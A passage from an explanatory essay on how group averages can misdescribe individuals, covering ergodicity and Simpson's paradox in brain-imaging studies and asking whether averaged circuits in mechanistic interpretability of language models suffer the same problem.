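In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar generalized the argument using ergodicity, a concept from statistical physics. A process is ergodic if its statistics across individuals at one time equal those of each individual over time. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* illustrates this with a spreadsheet in which each row is a person and each column a day. If the process is ergodic, a column has the same mean and standard deviation as a row. If smoking were ergodic and 20% of a population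 smoked, everyone would be a smoker for 20% of their life.

Ergodicity requires two conditions:

- **Homogeneity:** every individual follows the same laws.
- **Stationarity:** each individual's statistics, such as the mean level and how strongly one moment depends on the last, stay constant over time.

Smoking violates homogeneity, because some people never smoke. Learning violates stationarity, because learners improve.

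Mattoni, Fisher and colleagues (2025) apply these conditions to brain imaging in *Group-to-Individual Generalizability and Individual-Level Inferences in Cognitive Neuroscience*. They point out that most studies report group averages or correlations between people, but many of the field's theories, including any theory about the neural mechanism of a behaviour, concern processes within a person. Researchers apply group results to individuals by assuming ergodicity, usually without saying so. Mattoni and colleagues suggest that most processes in cognitive neuroscience don't meet the two conditions, and that comparisons between people are therefore the wrong evidence for such theories.

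### How a relationship can reverse

If every person contributes the same number of measurements of two quantities, x and y, the covariance of the pooled data splits exactly into two parts:

Cov(x, y) = Cov(x̄ᵢ, ȳᵢ) + average over people of Covᵢ(x, y)

Here x̄ᵢ and ȳᵢ are person i's means. The first term on the right measures whether people with a high average x also have a high average y. The other term measures whether x and y rise and fall together within a person. The table gives an example with three people.

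| Person | Measurements (x, y) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B | (2, 4), (3, 3), (4, 2) | (3, 3) |
| C | (4, 6), (5, 5), (6, 4) | (5, 5) |

The covariance is 8/3 between people and −2/3 within people, so the total is 2. In the pooled data, x and y correlate at 0.6, although the three means correlate at 1 and each person's own measurements correlate at −1. A researcher who measured each person only on the first occasion would get (0, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 6), a perfect positive correlation. Measuring a thousand more such people once each would not reveal the slope within people, because any slope within people is compatible with any slope between them.

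Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, take an example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. Experienced typists are faster than beginners and make fewer mistakes, so across people, speed goes with accuracy. But any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups. Someone who concludes from the group trend that typing faster would make a person more accurate commits the ecological fallacy. As Kurz (2019) notes in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, researchers often credit the idea to the sociologist William Robinson, who wrote about it in 1950, but the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had described it in 1939.

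Fisher and colleagues reanalysed six datasets with many measurements per person to find out how much this matters in practice. In one of them, 78 people, 43 of whom had an anxiety disorder or depression, rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. For each dataset, Fisher and colleagues computed statistics for each person over time and for each occasion across people. The averages of the two sets of statistics agreed to some degree, but the variance was two to four times larger among individuals. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* singles out the example of fear and avoidance. Fear and avoidance always correlated positively across people, but within people, one subgroup showed no correlation, and a few individuals seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

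The method probably explains part of the difference in variance. Correlations across people tend to be similar from one occasion to the next because the same people appear on every occasion, whereas each correlation over time comes from a different person. The exceptions among individuals are better evidence, and they also occur outside these datasets. People with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average, but *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* cites a study that followed 30 people individually and found that the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person.

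### The stop-signal study

Few researchers had tested the argument on brain activity before Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026). In *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, they analysed scans of 4,423 children from the ABCD Study, one of the datasets that Marek and colleagues used.

In the scanner, each child did 360 trials of a stop-signal task. An arrow appeared, and the child pressed a button to indicate its direction. On 60 of the trials, a stop signal followed the arrow, and the child had to hold back the press. The usual measure of performance is the stop-signal reaction time, the time it takes to cancel the response. Nobody can observe it directly, because a successful stop leaves no response to time. Traditional methods therefore combine many trials into a single estimate per person, so they can't be used to study how stopping varies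 within a person.

Mistry and colleagues used a model that yields an estimate for each stop trial. It treats the trial as a race between a process that produces the button press and a process that cancels it, and the child stops in time if the cancelling process finishes first. The speed of the cancelling process depends partly on how many trials have passed since the last stop signal, because the child may have come to expect another one. The model also estimates how likely the child was to deliberately delay responding in case a stop signal appeared, and how long such delays lasted.

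The researchers then ran two analyses of each measure. To compare children, they correlated each child's average with that child's average brain response during successful stopping. To study variation within children, they estimated how each child's brain signal changed with the measure from trial to trial, then summarised the results across children. Many of the relationships had different signs in the two analyses.

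| Measure | Comparing children | Within a child, from trial to trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time on ordinary trials | Slower children had more activity in the default mode network | Slower trials had less activity there |
| Stop-signal reaction time | Children who stopped more slowly had less activity in most networks | Slower stops had more activity in five of these networks |
| Probability of deliberate delay | Almost no relationship | Higher probability went with less activity in control networks and more in the default mode network |
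| Length of deliberate delay | Children with longer delays had more activity in all 14 networks | Longer delays mostly went with less activity |

(The default mode network is a set of regions involved in daydreaming and thinking about oneself.)

Within a child, more activity in several of these networks accompanied slower stops, although the comparison between children might lead a researcher to conclude that more activity helps a child stop quickly. Mistry and colleagues suggest that the brain works harder on trials where the child is struggling to stop. They repeated the comparison between children with three other measures of brain activity, and the results between and within children differed in all 16 combinations of brain measure and behaviour. The reversal for ordinary reaction times is especially useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the model.

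The children also differed in how their expectation of a stop signal changed as ordinary trials went by. It grew in 1,936 children, which is the sensible response, and shrank in 2,487. In half of the networks, the within-child relationship between activity and stop-signal reaction time had opposite signs in these two groups. In the anterior salience network, which helps detect important events, slower stopping was associated with more activity in the full sample. That result came entirely from the children whose expectation shrank, and the other group showed no significant relationship.

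The within-child result in Mistry and colleagues' study is itself an average over thousands of children, which weakens the study's main contrast. They measure the size of this result as the mean of the children's coefficients divided by the standard deviation, which is about 0.15 for stop-signal reaction time in the anterior salience network. If the coefficients follow a bell curve, 56% of children have a positive coefficient and 44% a negative one. Some of the negative coefficients will be due to noise, since each child had only 60 stop trials, but nobody could safely apply the average to a particular child. In an earlier version of the paper, Mistry and colleagues counted the children whose own relationship ran opposite to the correlation between children and found the highest share in the same network, though this count doesn't separate real exceptions from noise either.

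The two analyses also use different brain measures. The main comparison between children uses the response to successful stops minus the response to ordinary trials, while the within-child analysis follows the signal from trial to trial without that subtraction. This difference could explain some of the change in sign, although the checks with other brain measures make it unlikely to explain all of it. The within-child relationships are also only correlations. A child spends longer on the decision in slow trials, but the regression treated every trial as an instant, so the signal could change more on slow trials just because the same activity lasted longer.

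The study gives good evidence that correlations between children are a poor guide to what changes within a child, but much less evidence about how any particular child's brain stops a movement.

### Regions with opposite effects in different people

With more trials per person, researchers can test individuals one at a time. *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered* (Nakuci, Yeon and colleagues, 2024) used about 700 trials from each of 50 adults, who judged whether a cloud of dots contained more red or more blue. The researchers divided the cortex into 200 regions. For each person and region, they used half the trials to learn how activity related to reaction time and the other half to test how well that relationship predicted it.

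At the group level, 12% of the regions predicted reaction time. In individual analyses, corrected for testing 50 people, 90% of the regions predicted reaction time in at least one person, but the average region did so in only 6.6% of people, or about three of the 50.

In 67% of the regions, higher activity predicted slower responses in at least one person and faster responses in at least one other. That is not far above chance, because with 50 people and a false positive rate of 5%, about half of the regions would show both directions even if activity had nothing to do with reaction time in anyone. After correction for 50 tests, 16.5% of the regions still showed both directions, whereas chance would produce fewer than one region in a thousand. The corresponding figure was also 16.5% in a second dataset, with 36 people and a different task. Under the strictest correction, for all 10,000 combinations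 of person and region, only 1% of the regions in the first dataset still showed both directions. Opposite relationships do occur, but it is hard to tell how common they are, because a test strict enough to exclude false positives also misses many real effects.

Nakuci and colleagues mention degeneracy as a possible cause. In neuroscience, the term means that different brain regions can perform the same computation, so two people may reach the same result by different routes. An average over such people would mix the routes.

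### A neuron built from averages

In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) demonstrated the effects of averaging across different neurons in a system they could inspect completely. A neuron's firing depends on its conductances, which measure how easily different ions pass through its membrane. In 22 preparations of the same type of crab neuron, three potassium conductances varied roughly three- to fourfold. Researchers who want to simulate a neuron usually average measurements like these and use the averages in the simulation.

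Golowasch and colleagues simulated 2,000 neurons with random values for five conductances. Of these, 164 fired in bursts of one spike each. They then simulated a neuron with the average conductances of those 164, and it fired three spikes per burst.

A burst has a second spike only when the sodium conductance and one particular potassium conductance are both large enough. A one-spike neuron can have a lot of either but not of both, so these neurons form an L on a graph of the two conductances. The mean of an L-shaped cloud can lie in the empty space between its arms. For example, one of these neurons had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20, and another had 50 and 100. Their midpoint, 225 and 60, has a fair amount of both. The researchers drew 500 more neurons from within one standard deviation of the mean, and only 28% of them fired single spikes.

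Averaging did work for the other bursting neurons. When Golowasch and colleagues averaged all the neurons that fired two spikes per burst, the averaged neuron also fired two, and the same held for neurons that fired more. They conclude that averaging fails whenever the mean lies outside the region that the individuals occupy. Means and variances don't reveal when this happens, so researchers need to measure several conductances together in the same cell. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) searched for simulated three-neuron networks that could reproduce rhythms recorded from 99 lobsters. They raise the related objection that averaging treats differences between animals as experimental noise, when these may be an essential characteristic of the nervous system.

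### When an average is still a fair guide

Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings carry over to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried (2019) objected in a published reply, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, that this condition is too strict. If researchers can identify how individuals differ and adjust for it, the inference from group to individual may still be sound. Adolf and Fried therefore treat ergodicity as a matter of degree.

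In the covariance example, the process isn't ergodic because the three people's means differ. But subtracting each person's own mean leaves three identical downward lines, so the average of their slopes is right for everyone. The researcher went wrong by comparing different people instead of averaging the relationships within each person.

Differences in timing can have the same effect. *Beyond Structure and Change*, a study of cognitive development, notes that children may follow the same course at different speeds. Their development is then not ergodic, although it has the same structure in every child. Estes's sudden learners could be another example, since each might solve the task in the same way but on a different trial.

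Full ergodicity requires every statistic to match between the group and the individual, but a researcher usually wants to carry over only one or two. The claim that most brain processes violate it is therefore plausible, but it undermines inferences from group to individual less than it seems to. A violation means that a particular inference needs checking. Whether the inference is wrong depends on how individuals differ. In the examples where it went badly wrong, they differed in the sign of an effect or in which combination of parts produced the behaviour.

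### What would have to be true of networks

Mistry and colleagues end by suggesting that their results may matter for interpreting artificial neural networks, but they don't explain how. Their main result, Simpson's paradox, has no direct counterpart in the standard method for finding circuits. The reversals arose because the study compared average activity and average behaviour across children. The standard method averages effects on single prompts, so it is closer to the within-child analysis.

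Reversals could occur when researchers compare models. Suppose that, across 20 language models, those with stronger name mover heads are better at completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. It wouldn't follow that any one model does better on the prompts where its name mover heads are more active. Those might be the hardest prompts, just as brain activity was higher when children struggled to stop.

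The argument counts against averaged circuits only if homogeneity fails across prompts. That would mean either that different prompts for the same task depend on different components, or that the same component helps on some prompts and hurts on others. Differences in strength alone would matter less. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference on one prompt and 4 on another, the average of 3 is wrong for both prompts but still identifies the right head.

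Stationarity can fail in a brain scan because people tire, learn and grow drowsy. A trained model's weights don't change between prompts, and running the same prompt twice produces the same computation, but the mix of prompts can change. If a model processes one prompt template differently from another, an average over the first is a poor guide to the second, much as a scan of an alert person is a poor guide to the same person half asleep.

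The simulated neurons suggest another way an averaged circuit can be wrong. Suppose a model has two routes to the right answer, and one head accounts for the whole effect on half of the prompts while another head does so on the other half. On average, each head has half of the total effect, so the averaged circuit includes both, although the model never uses both on the same prompt. Because it includes both routes, the circuit could still reproduce the model's answer on every prompt, and a high faithfulness score would not reveal the problem. To discover the two routes, a researcher would have to compare the heads' effects on each prompt.

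If the individuals are model instances, the argument holds only if separate training runs produce different mechanisms for the same behaviour, as different conductances produced the same single spikes. Comparing instances is also harder than comparing prompts, because heads in the same position in two networks may not do the same job. Matching heads by what they do before averaging would solve this problem if training runs only put the same mechanism in different places, as shifting the five error curves does. But if the mechanisms themselves differ, no matching will make the average describe any of the networks.

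## The view that the warning does not apply because a network can be examined completely

A brain scan is a noisy recording of a moment that won't recur, whereas an interpretability researcher can run the same prompt again on the same network and read every number in the computation. If averages in brain imaging mislead because researchers can't observe the individual well enough to check them, interpretability may not have the same problem.

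### Olah's comparison

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, listed the differences between the two fields in a short essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He was struck by how much easier his job was than a neuroscientist's. Four of the differences are relevant to averages.

| | Brain imaging | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Noisy: connectivity had a reliability of 0.39 to 0.79 in the three largest datasets | No recording noise |
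| Observations per individual | Minutes of scanning, or a few hundred trials | Every neuron's response to millions of inputs |
| Evidence about causes | Mostly correlations | Researchers can read every weight, and disable or edit any part |
| Individuals | Every brain is different, and participants leave | Everyone can study an identical copy |

Olah's other points matter less here. For example, image-recognition networks reuse weights across the picture, so they have few distinct neurons to study. He counts about 1,000 in the early layers of the network InceptionV1, compared with 150 million in the first visual area of the human cortex.

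Others have since made the same comparison. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes interpretability as an artificial neuroscience with full observability, in which researchers can run any counterfactual experiment. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the field's observations "exactly precise" and its experiments "perfectly reproducible". Neuroscientists make a similar point in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), which contrasts perfect access to every computation in a network with noisy, limited access to brains. Olah told a neuroscience conference in 2026 that language models are easier to study than the brain, according to an attendee's account in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026).

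None of these writers applies the comparison to the problem of averages, so the argument against the warning has to be reconstructed, roughly as follows. An imaging researcher uses a group average partly because the data on each person are poor, but an averaged circuit summarises prompts that an interpretability researcher can examine one by one. Anyone who doubts that the circuit describes a particular prompt can run that prompt and check.

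How much complete examination helps depends on which of three brain imaging problems each of its advantages removes: small effects, measurement noise, or averages that cancel out differences between individuals.

### Measurement noise

Networks can be recorded without noise, which removes the second problem. With perfect reliability, an observed correlation equals the true one. Chatbots do give different answers to the same question because software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, but the probabilities themselves don't change.

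Examining a network completely does not solve the other two problems. The correlations with behaviour would have been weak even with perfect scans, and measuring a network perfectly does not change the true differences between prompts.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how large those differences are. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the researchers computed the effect of each connection on each prompt exactly, by replacing its value and rerunning the model. A connection's effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. Instrument error can't explain this variation, because the effects were computed exactly. The researchers did this for only one task and one small model, since exact computation requires a lot of computing power.

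How serious a spread of that size is depends on how the effects are distributed. Suppose a connection's effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Then the connection helps on nearly every prompt, and the average is a fair guide to which connections matter. But a connection with an effect of 1 on 80% of prompts and no effect on the other 20% also has a standard deviation of half its mean, and its average is wrong for that 20%. The scores for single prompts would show which case applies, and a researcher who has computed the average already has them.

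In practice, researchers reintroduce some error when they use fast approximations such as edge attribution patching. When Méloux and colleagues used this method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Unlike scanner noise, this error is the same every time, so running the method again on the same prompt doesn't reduce it.

### Observations per individual

The stop-signal study had only 60 stop trials per child. If the individual is a model instance, a researcher can collect millions of trials.

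If the individual is a prompt, repeating it gives no new information, but the researcher can ask any number of different questions about it, limited only by the computation they require. Scoring each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections exactly, with two runs of the model per connection, takes about 65,000 runs for one prompt and about 32 million for 500.

This advantage makes the third imaging problem avoidable, because a researcher with good data on every individual can study the differences that averaging cancels. Researchers who follow the standard method for finding circuits choose to discard those differences. More observations don't make a small effect larger, but they do let researchers measure its size precisely.

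### Correlation and intervention

Researchers can't tell from a near-zero correlation between a region's activity and behaviour whether the region does the same job in everyone or different people use different regions. In a neural network, they can distinguish these cases by ablating, or disabling, a component on each prompt in turn and seeing where the behaviour fails. Olah cites work that removed trees and windows from a network's generated pictures by ablating neurons, and other work that blinded a game-playing agent to one kind of enemy without affecting its other skills.

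The strongest part of the case against the warning is probably that researchers can run a network on the same prompt with and without an intervention. Neuroscientists who stimulate a brain region during a trial can't observe that same trial without the stimulation, so they compare the average of many stimulated trials with the average of many trials without it. In a network, if the logit difference on a prompt is 4 normally and 2.5 with a head ablated, researchers can tell without any averaging that the ablation lowered it by 1.5 on that prompt.

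Intervention also avoids much of the problem of small effects, because a researcher no longer has to predict behaviour from weak natural variation. But a component's own effect can still be small if many components contribute to the behaviour. For example, a circuit with one or two per cent of GPT-2 small's connections contains 325 to 650 connections.

The effect of ablating a component, even when measured exactly, can differ from what the component itself does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when an attention head is ablated, later components partly compensate, by different amounts on different inputs. Suppose a head always adds 2 to the logit difference. If later heads restore 0.5 on one prompt and 1.5 on another, the measured effects of ablation are 1.5 and 0.5, although the head's contribution was the same. Some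 of the variation in ablation effects between prompts may therefore come from compensation.

Hu and colleagues describe a parallel in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately stops a finch from singing, but destroying the same region disrupts its song only for a while. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that the region feeds into, which makes the region seem more important to singing than it is. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in language models, where researchers can sometimes change a model's knowledge of a concept by editing one place even when they have strong evidence that the model stores the concept somewhere else.

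### Identical copies

Interpretability researchers can keep returning to the same neurons, whereas neuroscientists lose access to the ones they study because probes have to come out and animals die. Olah and his collaborators all knew that neuron 4c:447 in the standard InceptionV1 is a car detector, and they could build on each other's findings about it.

Olah's point is about collaboration, but identical copies also make it easier to generalize from a study. A drug trial has to support conclusions about patients who weren't in it, and those patients have different bodies. When a company deploys a language model, millions of people use copies with the same weights. A finding about how those weights process a prompt holds for every copy that receives the same prompt. If each set of weights counts as one individual, the copies are all the same individual, and a researcher who studies one has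 studied the whole population.

Researchers studying a deployed model don't need to know whether their results carry over to other individuals, so the three imaging problems, which affect comparisons between individuals, don't apply. This difference from brain imaging is important for safety work, where the aim is often to check one particular system.

A complete examination of a network applies only until its weights change. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, changes them, and retraining produces a new individual. *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (Trott, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who finds that two heads in the fourth layer of a small model keep track of noun phrases. If someone retrained the model from a different random start, there would be basically no reason to expect the heads with the same numbers to do that job, because the numbering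 within a layer is arbitrary. Whether other heads would do it is a separate question.

Identical copies of a model still receive very different prompts from millions of users, so all the variation that was spread across people in the imaging studies is now within a single individual, the model.

### Complete access to a microprocessor

People who stress researchers' access to networks also tend to admit that this access hasn't produced understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that we understand each part of a network but not the system as a whole. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording noted that researchers had all the weights and elementary operations of a trained network, but no compact description of how it worked.

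Kording and Eric Jonas had earlier tested the point on a system that people do understand. *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020) recounts that they simulated the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors that ran the Apple I and the Atari video game console, and studied it as a neuroscientist would study a brain. The standard methods produced results that closely resembled those in neuroscience papers, but none of the methods revealed how the chip works.

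Jonas and Kording used neuroscience tools, and circuit methods might do better on the same chip. But their result shows that researchers can fail to understand a system even when it has no noise and they have full access to it. The problem in the imaging studies was different, since the averages were often sound and the trouble came from applying them to individuals.

### Many explanations for one tiny network

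Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) challenge this view more directly in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks so small that they could list and test every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

A network can compute XOR in several ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It can also check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and accept either. An explanation of the network should specify which method it uses and which neurons carry out each step.

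The researchers looked for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They cut the network down to every possible circuit and ran each one alone. Of these, 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings, or about 45,500 in total.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they swapped in activity from other inputs and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

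The median number of explanations found by the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

The measurements had no noise and the researchers had complete access, so noise and limited access can't be the cause. But the result weakens the case for access less than one would think from the numbers. The network's computation on a given input is a single, fully determined series of numbers, and the tests only fail to single out a simplified account of it. Running a circuit alone shows that its parts are enough to produce the answer, and in a network with redundant parts, many subsets will be enough. This doesn't show that the full network relies on each of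 those subsets in the same way.

Méloux and colleagues also accept that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. They concede that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. In one larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

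High faithfulness is weaker evidence for an averaged circuit than it looks, because even a circuit that matches the model on every input may be one of many that do.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found voxels that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. With 100,000 voxels and a 5% threshold, about 5,000 will pass by chance even if none respond to the pictures.

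*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness as brain imaging and needs the safeguards that brain imaging had to adopt. Its example is BERT, a language model, with random weights. The model had learned nothing, so it couldn't contain a mechanism for recognising sentiment. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated patterns in its activity with whether each review was positive. Several correlations were significant, which with 300 sentences requires a correlation of only about 0.11.

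This matters for Olah's comparison because false positives in a salmon study might be attributed to scanner noise, which is absent here. A fixed network gives exactly the same activity for a sentence every time. False positives still arise because some patterns happen to line up with the labels in one sample of sentences, and measuring the activity perfectly does not prevent this.

Correcting for the number of tests removes these correlations, as it did for the salmon. A harder case is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activity. A probe on the random BERT also did better than chance, presumably because the words in a review carry information about sentiment, and random weights scramble that information without destroying it. Comparing the probe with chance would suggest that even this random network represents sentiment, so it is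 more useful to compare a probe on a trained network with one on a randomised network.

*The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends that researchers run the same analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism, report how much their results vary, and state exactly what they are claiming. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. Much of this takes little computation. Twenty randomised versions are enough for a test at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048, and some kinds of randomisation need at most one run of the model.

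The paper grants that interpretability is in a better position than other sciences because researchers can access the whole system and intervene on it without limit. Neuroscientists can't build a person with normal anatomy and random connections to use as a control. Interpretability researchers still have to apply the safeguards, though full access makes this easier.

### Prompts can only be sampled

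According to Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, researchers can test a network's response to "any possible input". They can test any one input, but they cannot test them all. GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts.

The 15 templates and 100 names for indirect object identification give 148,500 combinations of a template and an ordered pair of names, before varying the places and objects. A researcher could run them all on GPT-2 small. But people can pose the same problem in countless other sentences, and a circuit for the task is supposed to cover those too.

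A sample can't rule out rare exceptions. Suppose a component matters on all 10,000 randomly chosen prompts. At 95% confidence, it could still be irrelevant on up to 0.03% of prompts. For a model that answers 100 million prompts a day, that means up to 30,000 exceptions daily. Even this estimate assumes that the sample resembles what users type, and people trying to make a model misbehave don't choose prompts at random.

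With complete access, researchers therefore do not need to rely on an average for a prompt they already have. They can directly examine how the network processes it, which is rarely possible for a moment in a person's brain. For prompts that nobody has seen yet, they still have to generalise from the ones they tested, and the average is a good guide only to the extent that those prompts are alike.

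Researchers might avoid the need for sampling by reading a network's algorithms directly from its weights. Olah argues that this is possible in principle because the weights determine everything the network does, and that an algorithm would cover inputs nobody had tried. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a similar hope for blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Developers can currently find jailbreaks only by trial and error, but might be able to block them systematically if they could see inside the model. That would take a far better understanding than researchers have now. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that methods for explaining what happens inside networks have fallen behind what the networks can do.

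## The view that individuals should be studied first and averaged afterwards

A researcher who can examine any single prompt still has to turn results from several hundred prompts into a general statement. Neuroscientists have the same problem with people. Some solve it by collecting enough data on each person to trust that person's result, working out which parts of different brains correspond, and only then averaging.

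After Marek and colleagues showed how weak most correlations between brain and behaviour are, Gratton, Nelson and Gordon (2022), in *Brain-behavior correlations*, wrote that researchers can get reliable results either by scanning enough people to detect small effects or by designing focused studies in which the effects are larger. Rosenberg and Finn (2022) also defend small, careful studies, and mention three that scanned only 19 people in total and changed how researchers think about the brain.

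### Ten people scanned for hours

Gordon, Laumann and colleagues (2017) scanned ten adults aged 24 to 34 for *Precision functional mapping of individual human brains*. Each person spent five hours in the scanner at rest, six hours doing tasks and three and a half hours having structural scans. Every session began at midnight, partly because scanner time was cheaper then. The Transmitter puts the usual price at upwards of $600 an hour. At that rate, the 14.5 hours would cost at least $8,700 per person.

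The researchers tested how much data a person's map needs by comparing random portions of each person's resting scans with a separate 70 minutes of scans from the same person. Most measures were unreliable with less than 10 minutes of data, a typical amount. Connectivity between regions needed about 30 minutes to reach an average agreement of 0.85, and sorting regions into networks needed about 90 minutes. One participant, who kept falling asleep, had much less reliable data than the others even after five hours.

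Gordon and Nelson (2021), two members of the team, recall that earlier maps of individuals often looked "noisy and strange" and that they distrusted these maps. They changed their minds when they had so much data per person that noise could no longer explain the oddities.

Some features missing from the group map were common among the ten people. In seven of them, a patch low in the front of the brain, near the midline, belonged to the salience network. Researchers had long regarded this area as a core part of the default mode network. In one participant, two neighbouring spots in this area had very different connections to the rest of the brain, but the difference almost disappeared in the ten-person average. Three other missing features appeared in five or six people.

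The average also differed from the individuals in the overall layout of the networks. In the average of the ten, two networks involved in control and attention were at the centre with the others around them, as in earlier group studies. None of the ten individuals had this layout. In eight of them, the control and attention networks formed a ring with the default mode network, and in the other two they formed a chain. Because the sample was only ten people, the average layout could still occur in up to about a quarter of the population (at 95% confidence).

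### How much of a brain network is individual

In *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors*, Gratton, Laumann and colleagues (2018) measured how much of a brain network people share, using data from nine of the same ten people. Each person had ten sessions, which included rest and four tasks. The researchers divided the cortex into 333 regions, computed the connectivity between every pair of regions, and then correlated the networks with each other. They averaged these correlations on a transformed scale, and the table shows the averages converted back.

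| Two networks from | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Different people, doing different tasks | 0.51 |
| Different people, doing the same task | 0.54 |
| The same person, doing different tasks | 0.79 |
| The same person, in the same session | 0.81 |
| The same person, doing the same task | 0.87 |

On the transformed scale, the similarity common to everyone makes up 39% of the total, and the extra similarity within a person makes up 36%. The group map therefore captures something real about each person, but misses a nearly equal share that is specific to that person.

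Brain networks measured during the same task are noticeably more alike when they come from one person, but hardly more alike when they come from two different people. Each task changes people's networks, but mostly in a different way in each person. Averaging those changes across people would keep only the small part they share.

This result is about connectivity, and the size of regions' responses to a task may vary less from person to person. Networks for attention and control also differed more between people than networks for seeing, hearing and moving, so a group average is a better guide to the latter.

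Researchers could use the same design on a language model by tracing a circuit for each prompt. They would then compare how much the circuits overlap when prompts share a template, share only a task, or share neither. If circuits overlapped almost as much across templates as within one, averaging over templates would lose little.

### Finding a region in each person before averaging

Averaging scans also requires knowing which part of one brain corresponds to which part of another. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) point out in *Divide and Conquer* that this is easy for a structure such as the amygdala, which researchers can see on an anatomical scan. Most regions of the cortex have no such visible borders. Researchers usually match them by their coordinates on a standard brain, but the same coordinates can fall in different functional regions in different people.

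Group analyses often miss the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, although every individual has one, according to *What are the advantages of functional localizers over traditional group-averaging methods?* from EvLab, the laboratory of the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko. Group analyses can also merge two neighbouring regions with different jobs into one that seems to do both.

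A functional localiser finds a region in each person with a short standard task. Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, had 24 adults read sentences and lists of made-up words. Within a few broad search areas, the researchers picked the 10% of voxels in each person that responded most strongly to sentences compared with made-up words. They could then measure how those voxels responded to something else, such as a memory task, and average the responses over people. The average combines regions that do the same thing, even if they are in slightly different places. A single 3.5-minute run was enough to find the language regions in individuals, so studying people individually doesn't always take hours of scanning.

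Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, show how poorly coordinates match across people. For each of 706 people, they selected the 20% of voxels that responded most to language, then counted how many people's selections included each location. Even the most common location appeared in only about 78% of them.

Within one language model, every prompt passes through the same heads and neurons, so researchers don't have to match components across prompts, but they do have to match word positions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) treats a neuron at the third word and the same neuron at the fifth word as different parts of a circuit. Suppose a neuron always detects that the subject of a sentence is plural. If the subject is the third word in one template and the fifth in another, the two circuits will seem not to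 share that neuron. Matching positions by their role in the sentence before averaging would be the equivalent of using a localiser in brain imaging.

Localisers correct for differences in where a process takes place, but two people may also solve a problem in different ways. *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function* (Seghier and Price, 2018) gives the example of adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 8. One person might add them one at a time, while another multiplies 8 by 9 and halves the result. Averaging their brain maps could hide regions that only one person used and combine the rest into a pattern that neither had. To avoid this, researchers have to sort people by strategy before averaging their maps.

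### Counting the individuals who show an effect

*Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) recommends testing each person separately for an effect, then using the number of positive results to estimate how common the effect is in the population.

Simulated data from 50 people, with 500 trials each, illustrate the difference between testing a group's average and testing each person. The effect was positive in some people and negative in others, and the true average was zero. The usual group test correctly found no average effect, but 32 of the 50 people had a significant effect of their own, whereas chance alone would produce two or three.

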